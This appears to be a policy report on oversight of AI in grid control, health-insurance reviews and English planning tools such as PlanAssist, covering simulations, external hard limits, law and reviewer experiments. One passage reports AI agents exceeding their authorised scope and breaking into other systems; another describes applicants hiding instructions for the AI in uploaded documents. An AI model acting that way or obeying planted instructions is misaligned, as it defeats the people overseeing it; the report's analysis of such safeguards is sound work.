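Poorer district for the whole hour: 100 megawatt-hours × €6,000 = €600,000

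Each district for half an hour: (50 × €10,000) + (50 × €6,000) = €800,000

A program that minimised this measure of cost would cut off the poorer district every time. Sharing the outage equally would cost €200,000 more by this measure, but willingness to pay partly reflects how much money people have. A regulator could reasonably decide that equal treatment is worth the extra cost. It could also reject the measure, or protect people who depend on medical equipment at home. The figures are invented, but any system that ranks districts has to deal with this problem. If nobody decides how, the outcome will depend on whichever cost estimates the developer happened to use.

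Some of these decisions also allow more time than others. When frequency is collapsing, relays have to disconnect the circuits engineers assigned to them in advance. If operators can see by lunchtime that supply will fall short in the evening, software can propose a rota of outages, and a person can review and change it before anybody loses power. The same priorities should apply in both cases, but only the sudden emergency justifies letting software act alone.

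### What AI may do in control rooms today

Most of the AI that grid operators describe has much less authority than the imaginary battery controller. ERCOT runs the grid that serves most of Texas. Its white paper on possible uses in grid operations and planning, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), describes machine learning that gives operators faster information and recommendations during critical moments. The California operator's pilot assistant for outage reports has even less authority than this kind of decision support.

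The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, says the paper examines a fast-growing field at a time when the power system is becoming more complicated. The paper can advise operators but, unlike NERC's standards, does not bind them.

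Utilities are testing more ambitious uses of AI. Utility Dive reports worries that it could bypass human decisions and cause the failures it was supposed to prevent. It also quotes an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, who expects people to stay involved in decisions for now, with AI giving them more relevant data. Nvidia sells hardware for these systems, so his assurance is not independent evidence, but it matches what grid operators say about their own tools.

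None of these tools has authority to decide alone which customers lose power. The harder choices will come if AI moves into local devices that act in under a second, as the Idaho National Laboratory expects. Operators may also give a model more authority gradually. When staff accept 99 out of 100 recommendations, approving each one can come to seem unnecessary, especially when the control room is busy.

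### RAND's simulation of a grid with many AI operators

A simulation from RAND, a US research organisation, offers some evidence about which limits matter. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing game-theory model of a grid, in which each player's results depend on what the others choose. The players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much electricity use to take on for the customers they represent.

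Each player tries to increase its own payoff. Generators have costs that rise with output, and aggregators benefit from consumption. Everyone also pays a large penalty if supply and demand do not match. The model measures the welfare of the whole system roughly as

welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand + network losses − generation|

The vertical bars mean that a surplus counts as much as a shortage, and λ is a number large enough to make the penalty for any mismatch large.

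At each step the simulation cuts some players off from the communications network at random. It then picks one player to reconsider its action. If that player still has a connection, it chooses among its available actions with the probability

probability of action a = exp(T × payoff of a) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

When T is high, the player is very likely to choose the action with the best payoff but still has a small chance of choosing a bad one. Lowering T makes the choice more random.

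Tapia and colleagues represented AI in this model as an advantage that some players had over others, not as a machine-learning system, and tested four advantages one at a time. In one test, AI-enabled players could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. In the other tests, AI-enabled players got more frequent turns, lost their connection half as often, or had a higher T. The main experiment used 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI-enabled operators of each type, and further runs gave the advantage to six generators only or to six aggregators only. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

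Only one advantage, the wider choice of actions, led to trouble. With one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, welfare rose towards its highest level, faster with three. With six or more of each type, it rose faster still, but a growing share of runs then fell to a much worse equilibrium, a state that the system tends to stay in. In the team's version of the original model, none of the runs that reached this worse equilibrium returned to the best outcome.

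| Set-up | Approximate welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| One AI-enabled operator of each type, with the full range of actions | −15,000 |
| Three of each type, with the full range | −16,000 |
| Worse equilibrium that more runs approached as AI-enabled operators with the full range became more common | −4,500,000 |
| AI-enabled operators limited to nearby actions, with their other advantages kept | −970,000 |

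The likely explanation is that a player with the full range of actions will occasionally make a very large mistake, which the next player may be unable to correct. For example, a generator can offset only part of an aggregator's error, and may then make an error of its own. Players with a narrow range can make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct. These players seem to have kept the system stable while they were in the majority.

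Narrowing the AI-enabled operators' range prevented the fall, with a result of −970,000, which was far better than the bad equilibrium but clearly worse than the best outcomes. The units don't translate directly into money or megawatts, so the order of the results matters more than the size of the gaps. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider range, still with limits, might keep the system stable and produce more welfare. An operator choosing how fast a battery may change its output faces a similar trade-off.

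Extra speed did not cause the fall in welfare. When the only change was that AI-enabled operators got more turns, welfare rose quickly to a stable level. This supports the view that fast action is less dangerous than a wide choice of actions. However, every operator in this test was restricted to nearby actions, so it cannot show that extra speed is safe for operators with the full range, who might make large mistakes more often because they choose more often.

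There are stronger reasons for caution. RAND released this working paper to invite informal peer review, and it tests only one algorithm. The team could not fully reproduce the earlier model by Wang and colleagues (2020). Both versions had a stable equilibrium far below zero, but only RAND's had the better outcome near zero. Different starting conditions or parameters might explain this. The fall in welfare from the better outcome to the worse one may therefore depend on how RAND built its version.

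The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so it could not reproduce the Iberian blackout. It has no central operator who can tell several players to act together, although Tapia and colleagues think such coordination might allow recovery from a bad state. Real AI systems may also be better at recognising terrible options than the model's random choice rule. The simulation gives a reason to test limits on the size of each action before many companies adopt similar systems, but it does not show that six AI operators are too many for a real grid.

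### Why the limits must sit outside the model

A model can break a limit that exists only in its training or instructions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during training or testing, and that some had broken into other organisations' systems. Those agents were not running power grids, but the incidents are a good reason not to rely on a model's own compliance when a wrong command could disconnect a city.

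A separate controller, using fixed rules and its own measurements, can enforce the limits. Suppose the AI model managing the batteries requests an extra 80 MW within a minute, and the limit is 50 MW. The request goes first to the controller, which blocks it, holds the batteries at their current output, records the request and alerts an operator. The model has no password or network connection that would let it command the batteries directly or edit the limit. Because the controller's rules are short and fixed, engineers can test them much more thoroughly than they can test the model.

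Independent measurements matter because a faulty sensor shared by the model and the controller could mislead both. Engineers also have to decide what happens after the controller refuses an action. Holding the current output is usually safe for a minute, but it could be dangerous if the grid is already short of power. The controller should also add up changes over time. Otherwise the model could make two changes of 40 MW within a minute, each of which passes its own check.

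Setting outer limits in advance also helps when the model changes. A supplier might update it every few months, and some of the effects may be impossible to predict. The limits can stay in place until an accountable body agrees to change them. Regulators would not need to debate every update, but they would still need to know if one changed how the model operated within the limits.

An external controller cannot catch every bad decision. If the limits allow a model to disconnect any of 20 districts, it could disconnect the poorest district each time without breaking a rule. The limits have to include priorities for disconnection, or somebody has to check the pattern of decisions afterwards. A controller also does little about an AI tool that only gives advice, because the operator can issue the harmful command. Rana, Kozhamzharova and Myeong have proposed a much broader framework, with 111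 controls for AI in the electricity sector. A regulator using it would still need to know which controls can physically stop a command and which only require documentation.

### What regulators know

State regulators in the United States are still finding out which AI systems utilities have. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to order the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities had 60 days to file their first reports and that officials consider the effort among the first of its kind in the country. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

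The commission accepts that AI may benefit customers. Utilities already use it for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The commission's staff regard the failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk, and there are also concerns about privacy and about models that invent information. For now, WXXI News describes a duty to report but no new restriction on what the systems may do. The commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

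Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's regulator for a similar review in October 2026. Tong said utilities were certainly using AI but that the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The petition asks for details of each system, including the level of human oversight and the rules governing its use. It cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026).

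Arizona has also opened an inquiry, but as of August 2026 state utility commissions had apparently issued no guidance on utilities' use of AI. Existing reliability standards and utility law still apply, but where they do not mention AI, the utility or its supplier will probably choose most of the limits on a new system, and the public may not learn what they are.

Commissions could sensibly start with an inventory, since they cannot set limits on systems they do not know about. They would learn more by asking which commands each system can send without approval, who set its limits and who can change them than by asking only for products and types of AI, because the same forecasting model could inform an operator at one company and control equipment at another. For any system that can affect who loses power, they should also ask in what order customers would be disconnected and why.

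## Human approval: what it must include and what the law requires

When software must act within seconds, nobody has time to approve its actions. Planning applications and treatment requests can wait for a person to read them, so legislators often rely on human approval for these decisions. But people can approve a proposal without checking it, and some laws require little more than a person's presence.

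### When approval is a real check

Approval is a check only if the reviewer could realistically have refused, which requires authority in practice. A planning officer may have full legal power to reject an AI draft, but that power is weaker if a manager has to agree to every departure from it. The reviewer also needs enough time and some information that does not come from the AI, such as the original drawings or the patient's medical record. A reviewer who lacks competence in the subject may miss an error even with all the relevant information.

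The reviewer must also be free to disagree without a penalty. Suppose an insurer's doctor needs one minute to accept a recommended refusal but 15 minutes to overrule it, because overruling it requires written reasons. If the insurer expects 30 cases an hour, a doctor who disagrees four times has used up the hour. The target then has much the same effect as an instruction to agree.

One missing condition can make the others useless. Even a specialist with an hour for each case will probably miss a measurement the AI made up if the file contains only the AI's summary.

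The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software does not show whether they are checking it well. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that European and British data-protection guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reverse 50, or 5 per cent. One reverses 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, which leaves 10 + 10 = 20 errors. The other reverses 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones, which leaves 45 + 45 = 90 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

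### Approving a case, supervising a system or approving a policy

"Human oversight" in a law or a company's promise may refer to any of several arrangements. In one, an officer controls individual cases by approving each draft decision. Engineers often call this having a human "in the loop".

A control-room operator who watches automatic equipment and can stop it is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". If the operator misses a problem, the action goes ahead as if they had approved it. This arrangement needs fewer people but depends on them noticing problems in time.

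People can also approve the policy that software applies, as regulators do with the standards for protective relays. But a medical director who approves an insurer's coverage criteria does not consider the individual patients whom the software later turns down. An insurer that wants all three kinds of control could have its medical director approve the criteria, a clinician approve each refusal and a supervisor watch for a sudden rise in refusals.

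### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, because the person may have a button to press but too little information to know when to press it. The person may also control only a minor part of the process while the most morally important parts run without them.

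Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. In the adapted version, the process can include machines, and meaningful human control has two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. The condition borrows from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

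Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its results looked right because most of the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow.

Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace an outcome to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who properly understood the system and their responsibility for it. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink and drive. A pilot normally defers to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but has a duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them. The system's designers have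 a duty to make that check possible.

### Applying the conditions to a refused extension

Suppose a council's AI tool drafts a refusal for a two-storey extension because the extension would take too much light from the living room next door. The local plan protects daylight in living rooms. A planning officer reads the draft for a few minutes and approves the refusal.

The council can test tracking by changing the facts of the case. If the affected window belonged to a stairwell, the tool should no longer give loss of daylight to a living room as a reason to refuse. If the neighbour had made the same objection in one page instead of ten, the draft should stay the same. A model trained on past decisions might have learned that long objections tend to precede refusals, just as the image software learned to look for snow. The model would often be right, because bad designs attract objections.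 The officer could not spot this flaw from one draft, so the council would have to run altered cases before relying on the tool.

Someone also has to decide whose reasons the tool should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, whether they come from designers, operators or legislators. In planning, the relevant reasons are surely those in the plan that councillors adopted, along with the officer's judgement where policies conflict. If the vendor's engineers decided how much a family's need for space should count against a neighbour's light, the tool might still track human reasons, but not those of anyone accountable to the public. A tool can therefore be under meaningful human control without being under democratic control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals.

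The officer's name on the refusal is not enough to meet the tracing condition. If the officer knew that the tool often misread the scale of drawings and did not measure the extension, responsibility can be traced to the officer. It can be traced to the managers if they knew about the problem and kept quiet, or if they assigned the officer so many drafts that there was no time to check any drawings. If nobody at the council or the vendor understood how the tool handled drawings, the condition is not met, even though a qualified person signed the decision.

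### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, treats energy, planning and health very differently.

| Use of AI | Status under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of electricity | High-risk |
| Demand forecast that planners use to schedule power plants | Probably not high-risk unless it also has a safety function |
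| Public authority's assessment of eligibility for health care | High-risk, including when a company does it for the authority |
| Risk assessment and pricing for individual health insurance | High-risk |
| Private insurer's screening of requests for treatment | Unclear, because the entry on insurance does not mention treatment decisions |
| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances or triaging emergency patients | High-risk |
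| Assessing applications for planning permission | Not on the list |

A Dutch or Spanish municipality could therefore use AI to draft planning refusals without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. EU law does not apply to English councils. The Act's high-risk list does include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, so it could cover a tool that a court used in a planning dispute. Annex I provides a separate route to high-risk status for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices.

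The Act exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk label because they do not materially influence a decision. They might, for example, perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals. Software that sorts incoming medical files by date seems a reasonable candidate for the exemption. Software that summarizes the same files is a harder case, since leaving out one test result could change the reviewer's decision.

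### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that, where appropriate and proportionate, a system must enable its overseer to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

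Article 14 covers authority and competence fairly well. Separately, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. Article 14 does less to secure the other conditions for real approval. It sets no minimum time for a review, does not expressly require information from outside the system and does not protect a reviewer who disagrees. The system must help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does not necessarily prevent it.

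Article 14 requires human approval of each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum. Electricity and health care have no equivalent rule.

An AI controller for grid batteries could therefore act without human approval, as long as people could monitor and stop it. Its supplier would have to work out how to stop it safely, since switching the batteries off during a shortage could be dangerous.

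Article 14 requires that the people overseeing an AI system have the means to check it effectively, which goes beyond requiring their presence. It does not clearly require evidence that they catch errors. Even if a supplier provides good instructions and a working override, an overworked reviewer could still accept nearly everything.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover Annex III uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. *Article 14*, an annotated online edition of the text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Until then, a European health authority that wants to know whether its reviewers can oversee an eligibility tool will have to rely on other law or test the reviewers voluntarily.

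### US federal agencies

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It does not govern how private insurers or utilities run their own businesses. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions in certain uses, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the allocation of care in public insurance. They can rebut the presumption in writing.

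Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have someone outside the development team review the assessment. A named official must sign to accept the risk, which makes that decision easier to trace. The agency must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight, monitor the system and offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. OMB does not expect a person to approve the actions of safety mechanisms that must act immediately.

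Like Article 14, the memorandum requires more than having a person present. But an agency could probably satisfy its wording by testing only the software and not how well officials perform when using it. Small, temporary pilots that meet certain conditions are exempt from the minimum practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. Shortly afterwards, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported the results of inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others. The Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both general office assistants at a national laboratory, so the requirements no longer applied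 to them. That may have been right, since an office assistant does not necessarily make important decisions.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. It had reported more uses of AI in 2025 than any other agency, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without the update, outsiders could not check whether the department had broken the rules.

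The memorandum was still in use in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM thinks AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, because the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been too cautious in assuming that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

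OPM's description of a proper review requires much more of an official than a signature. But the guidance also makes testing less likely. Under OMB's memorandum, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Under OPM's reading, an agency that assumes its officials review the evidence independently can usually avoid the high-impact label, and so avoid having to run tests that might show the assumption is wrong. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without an agency classing it as high-impact. Hiring is outside the three fields this report covers, but a health agency could apply the same reasoning to software that recommends refusing care.

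### California's rule on medical necessity

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

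The law requires a competent human reviewer to approve each adverse decision and, unusually, specifies what independent information the reviewer must consider. Insurers must also base any AI-assisted assessment on the patient's own clinical information, not solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review the tools' performance.

The law therefore formally requires an effective check of the individual file. But it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes. If a physician opened the record and accepted a recommended refusal in under a minute, a regulator would have to establish whether the physician had actually considered the record. A log of which documents the physician opened would help, but it could not show how carefully the physician read them.

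The prohibition seems to leave insurers free to approve requests automatically, which makes sense if wrongful refusals are the main danger to patients. Its reach is limited because federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and states have little power over health plans that large employers fund themselves.

### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents, from before the AI Act was final. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that few had any evidence behind them, and that most research found that people could not do what the policies asked.

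An agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The case for requiring human discretion is stronger, but Green cites studies in which people tended to override correct algorithmic recommendations and follow incorrect ones. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in bad recommendations. Supervision is also inherently difficult when the agency bought the system because it was supposed to outperform the people supervising it.

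Green's second criticism, about legitimacy, is that a promise of human review can reassure the public about a system that an agency should never have bought. His example is a Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult risk scores when sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because scores that never change a sentence have no purpose, and if they do change sentences, the court needed to establish that they were good enough.

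The reviewer can then take the blame for other people's choices. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the software vendors blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for introducing a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An insurer could similarly give a doctor hundreds of cases a day and then blame the doctor for approving a bad refusal.

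### Evidence before adoption

Green would require agencies to justify a system before using it. They would first have to show that the use does not cross a moral "red line" and that the software suits the decision. His recommendations depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
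|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, reliable software could automatically check whether a planning application includes a site plan. Deciding whether a family's extra bedroom justifies a darker living room next door needs more discretion, so even accurate software should at most assist the person deciding.

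If people are to work with software, the agency would have to test the two together. Green suggests starting with members of the public in simple experiments, which are quick and cheap, then testing professionals in a laboratory. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency would then keep monitoring its use, because professionals may use the tool differently after a few months.

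The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an accountable body. For cities, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the usual process of publishing a draft rule and responding to comments. People higher up the organisation would therefore decide whether to adopt a system and take the blame for a bad one.

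### How far the objection goes

Some of Green's evidence suggests that human approval can work. In one study he cites, staff using a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for example by asking reviewers for a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's answer. The case for approval is probably stronger when reviewers have good information of their own, as a clinician with the full medical record does, than when they have only a score.

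Human approval can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. A patient may reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances before an insurer refuses treatment. But this supports California's requirement that reviewers read the record more than it supports requiring a signature, because a reviewer who defers to the software has not considered her circumstances.

Testing before adoption also takes time, and existing decisions are often slow or wrong. Green's standard partly accounts for this, because it requires software to improve on current decisions, not to be perfect. Having every small council run its own experiments would still be wasteful. A national body could test a planning tool once and publish the results, leaving each council to monitor how its own officers use it. Elected councillors would also need to take care when approving a tool, since they could pass a technical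 report as carelessly as an officer passes a draft.

None of these replies answers Green's point that even excellent reviewers cannot justify a system whose purpose is wrong. If an insurer set unreasonably strict criteria, doctors could accurately check every refusal against them, and patients would still go without care.

The evidence on reviewers is easier to dispute, because Green wrote before councils began using language models to draft planning reports, and much of it concerns people who saw a score or a prediction. A fluent draft may be more persuasive than a number, but it also contains reasons that an officer can check against the drawings.

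## How well human reviewers catch errors, and the test in English planning

A planning officer can check an AI draft against the drawings, but only testing can show how many errors officers catch. Most experiments on reviewers come from other fields, especially medicine. They suggest that reviewers help most when they have skill or information the software lacks.

### When people and software do worse together

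*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measurements of how people and AI performed together and apart. People usually did better with AI than without it. But on average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

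The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, working with the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task can often tell when to ignore advice, but those judging the hotel reviews did little better than chance by themselves, so they probably had no reliable way to tell.

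The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. Results were better when people created something, such as a text, but few of the experiments tested this. A planning report involves both kinds of task. The experiments also used older systems than the ones councils are now trying, so the averages are a poor guide to how any current tool would perform. But they show that adding a reviewer can make decisions less accurate.

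### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Newer experiments give professionals advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received sound recommendations throughout, while the others received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three misleading cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

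These physicians had more training than many overseers will get under the EU AI Act, but it did not protect them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would do better without it.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) studied time pressure in an experiment with 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved the estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

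Reviewers have particular trouble with errors that form a pattern across cases. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In later interviews, some said they had put their company's interests first, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. An officer who sees one planning draft at a time would have the same difficulty noticing that a tool regularly undervalued a certain kind of objection.

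Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert, and found that they deferred no more to the algorithm. The participants may have been wary because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The experiment also only compared the two sources of advice, so it does not show how often officials would accept a bad recommendation from either.

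An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot measure the effect of approving drafts for months. The nearest evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Still, officers who stop writing assessments might likewise become worse at spotting a bad one.

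### Arrangements in which people help

People working with AI did better in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software scored the scans for risk, and most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this group had 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent fewer readings, with almost no rise in false alarms. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

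Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that checked clinicians' decisions, rather than the other way round, at clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians examined patients and recorded their own decisions, and the model alerted them to possible mistakes. Physicians rated a sample of records from the 39,849 visits. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

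In both cases a skilled person examined the original evidence. The Swedish software mainly changed how many people read each scan, and the Kenyan clinicians had formed a view before they saw the model's comments. A tool that presents a finished assessment for approval gives the reviewer less reason to form an independent view.

### What PlanAssist does

PlanAssist, formerly called Augmented Planning Decisions, is a tool of this kind. MHCLG, England's housing ministry, is paying for it through an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty, according to the government press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (June 2026). Bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners helped to judge, and officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset received the winning version in May 2026. The three councils had volunteered, according to MHCLG's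 *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), and the ministry chose them because their planning environments and computer systems differ.

The tool first checks that an application's forms and drawings are complete. It then looks for restrictions on the site, such as orders protecting trees, compares the proposal with national and local policy, and searches for neighbours' objections. Finally it drafts a report with citations, which the officer can edit, according to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, the Spanish newspaper OKdiario's account of the trial. The draft includes a recommendation to accept the application, accept it with conditions or refuse it. Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* adds that officers can amend or overrule any recommendation.

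PlanAssist therefore only drafts for approval, but it is less clear how much of the reasoning it supplies. MHCLG promised in June that officers' responsibility for balancing competing considerations "will not change". But Dezeen reported that the ministry's contract award notice lists two relevant processes to be automated: reasoning about the decision, and evaluating the planning balance, which means weighing a proposal's benefits against its harms.

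Both descriptions can be true if the tool proposes a balance and the officer reconsiders it. But the officer would still start from a finished argument, and the experiments with misleading advice give some reason to doubt that officers would always notice when they disagreed with it.

### Extract and the data behind the draft

A second tool, Extract, has less authority. It converts old planning documents and maps into data that officers and other software can search. A language model takes details such as dates and locations from the text, and image-analysis software then traces the boundaries on the map, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*. The UK government's Incubator for AI developed Extract, which has been free to every planning authority in England since June 2026, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026).

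Inside Housing's *Government will roll out new Google-powered AI tool* reports that, in trials at Hillingdon, Exeter, and Nuneaton and Bedworth, Extract digitised each record in three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. After trials with 20 authorities, the government expected Extract to save an average council about 255 of the more than 500 hours it would otherwise spend on this work. These figures measure speed, but an officer also needs to know how often the software draws a boundary in the wrong place.

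A misplaced boundary could affect many later decisions. Suppose Extract leaves one street out of a conservation area, where stricter design rules apply. PlanAssist, using that data, drafts a report on a house there without mentioning the rules. The officer checks the council's digital map, which contains the same mistake, and finds nothing wrong. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) similarly argues that an officer can look up a policy that the draft misquotes, but a report that never mentions a restriction may look complete. It therefore recommends comparing drafts with source records and current drawings.

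The firm also warns that an applicant could hide instructions for the AI in an uploaded document. Google says running its Gemini model on its own cloud service helps the government reduce this risk. Reviewers would still need to watch for it, because applicants supply much of the material PlanAssist reads and have an interest in the result.

### What the 58 per cent measures

The government and Google DeepMind announced the results of the first tests on 30 and 31 October 2026. The reliability of the main figures depends partly on their sources.

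| Claim | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 58 per cent less time | Officers' work on assessing householder applications | Government and Google DeepMind |
| Over 70 per cent of reports approved unchanged | Officers' acceptance of the tool's drafts | Google DeepMind |
| Eight weeks cut to four | A target for the average processing time | Government |

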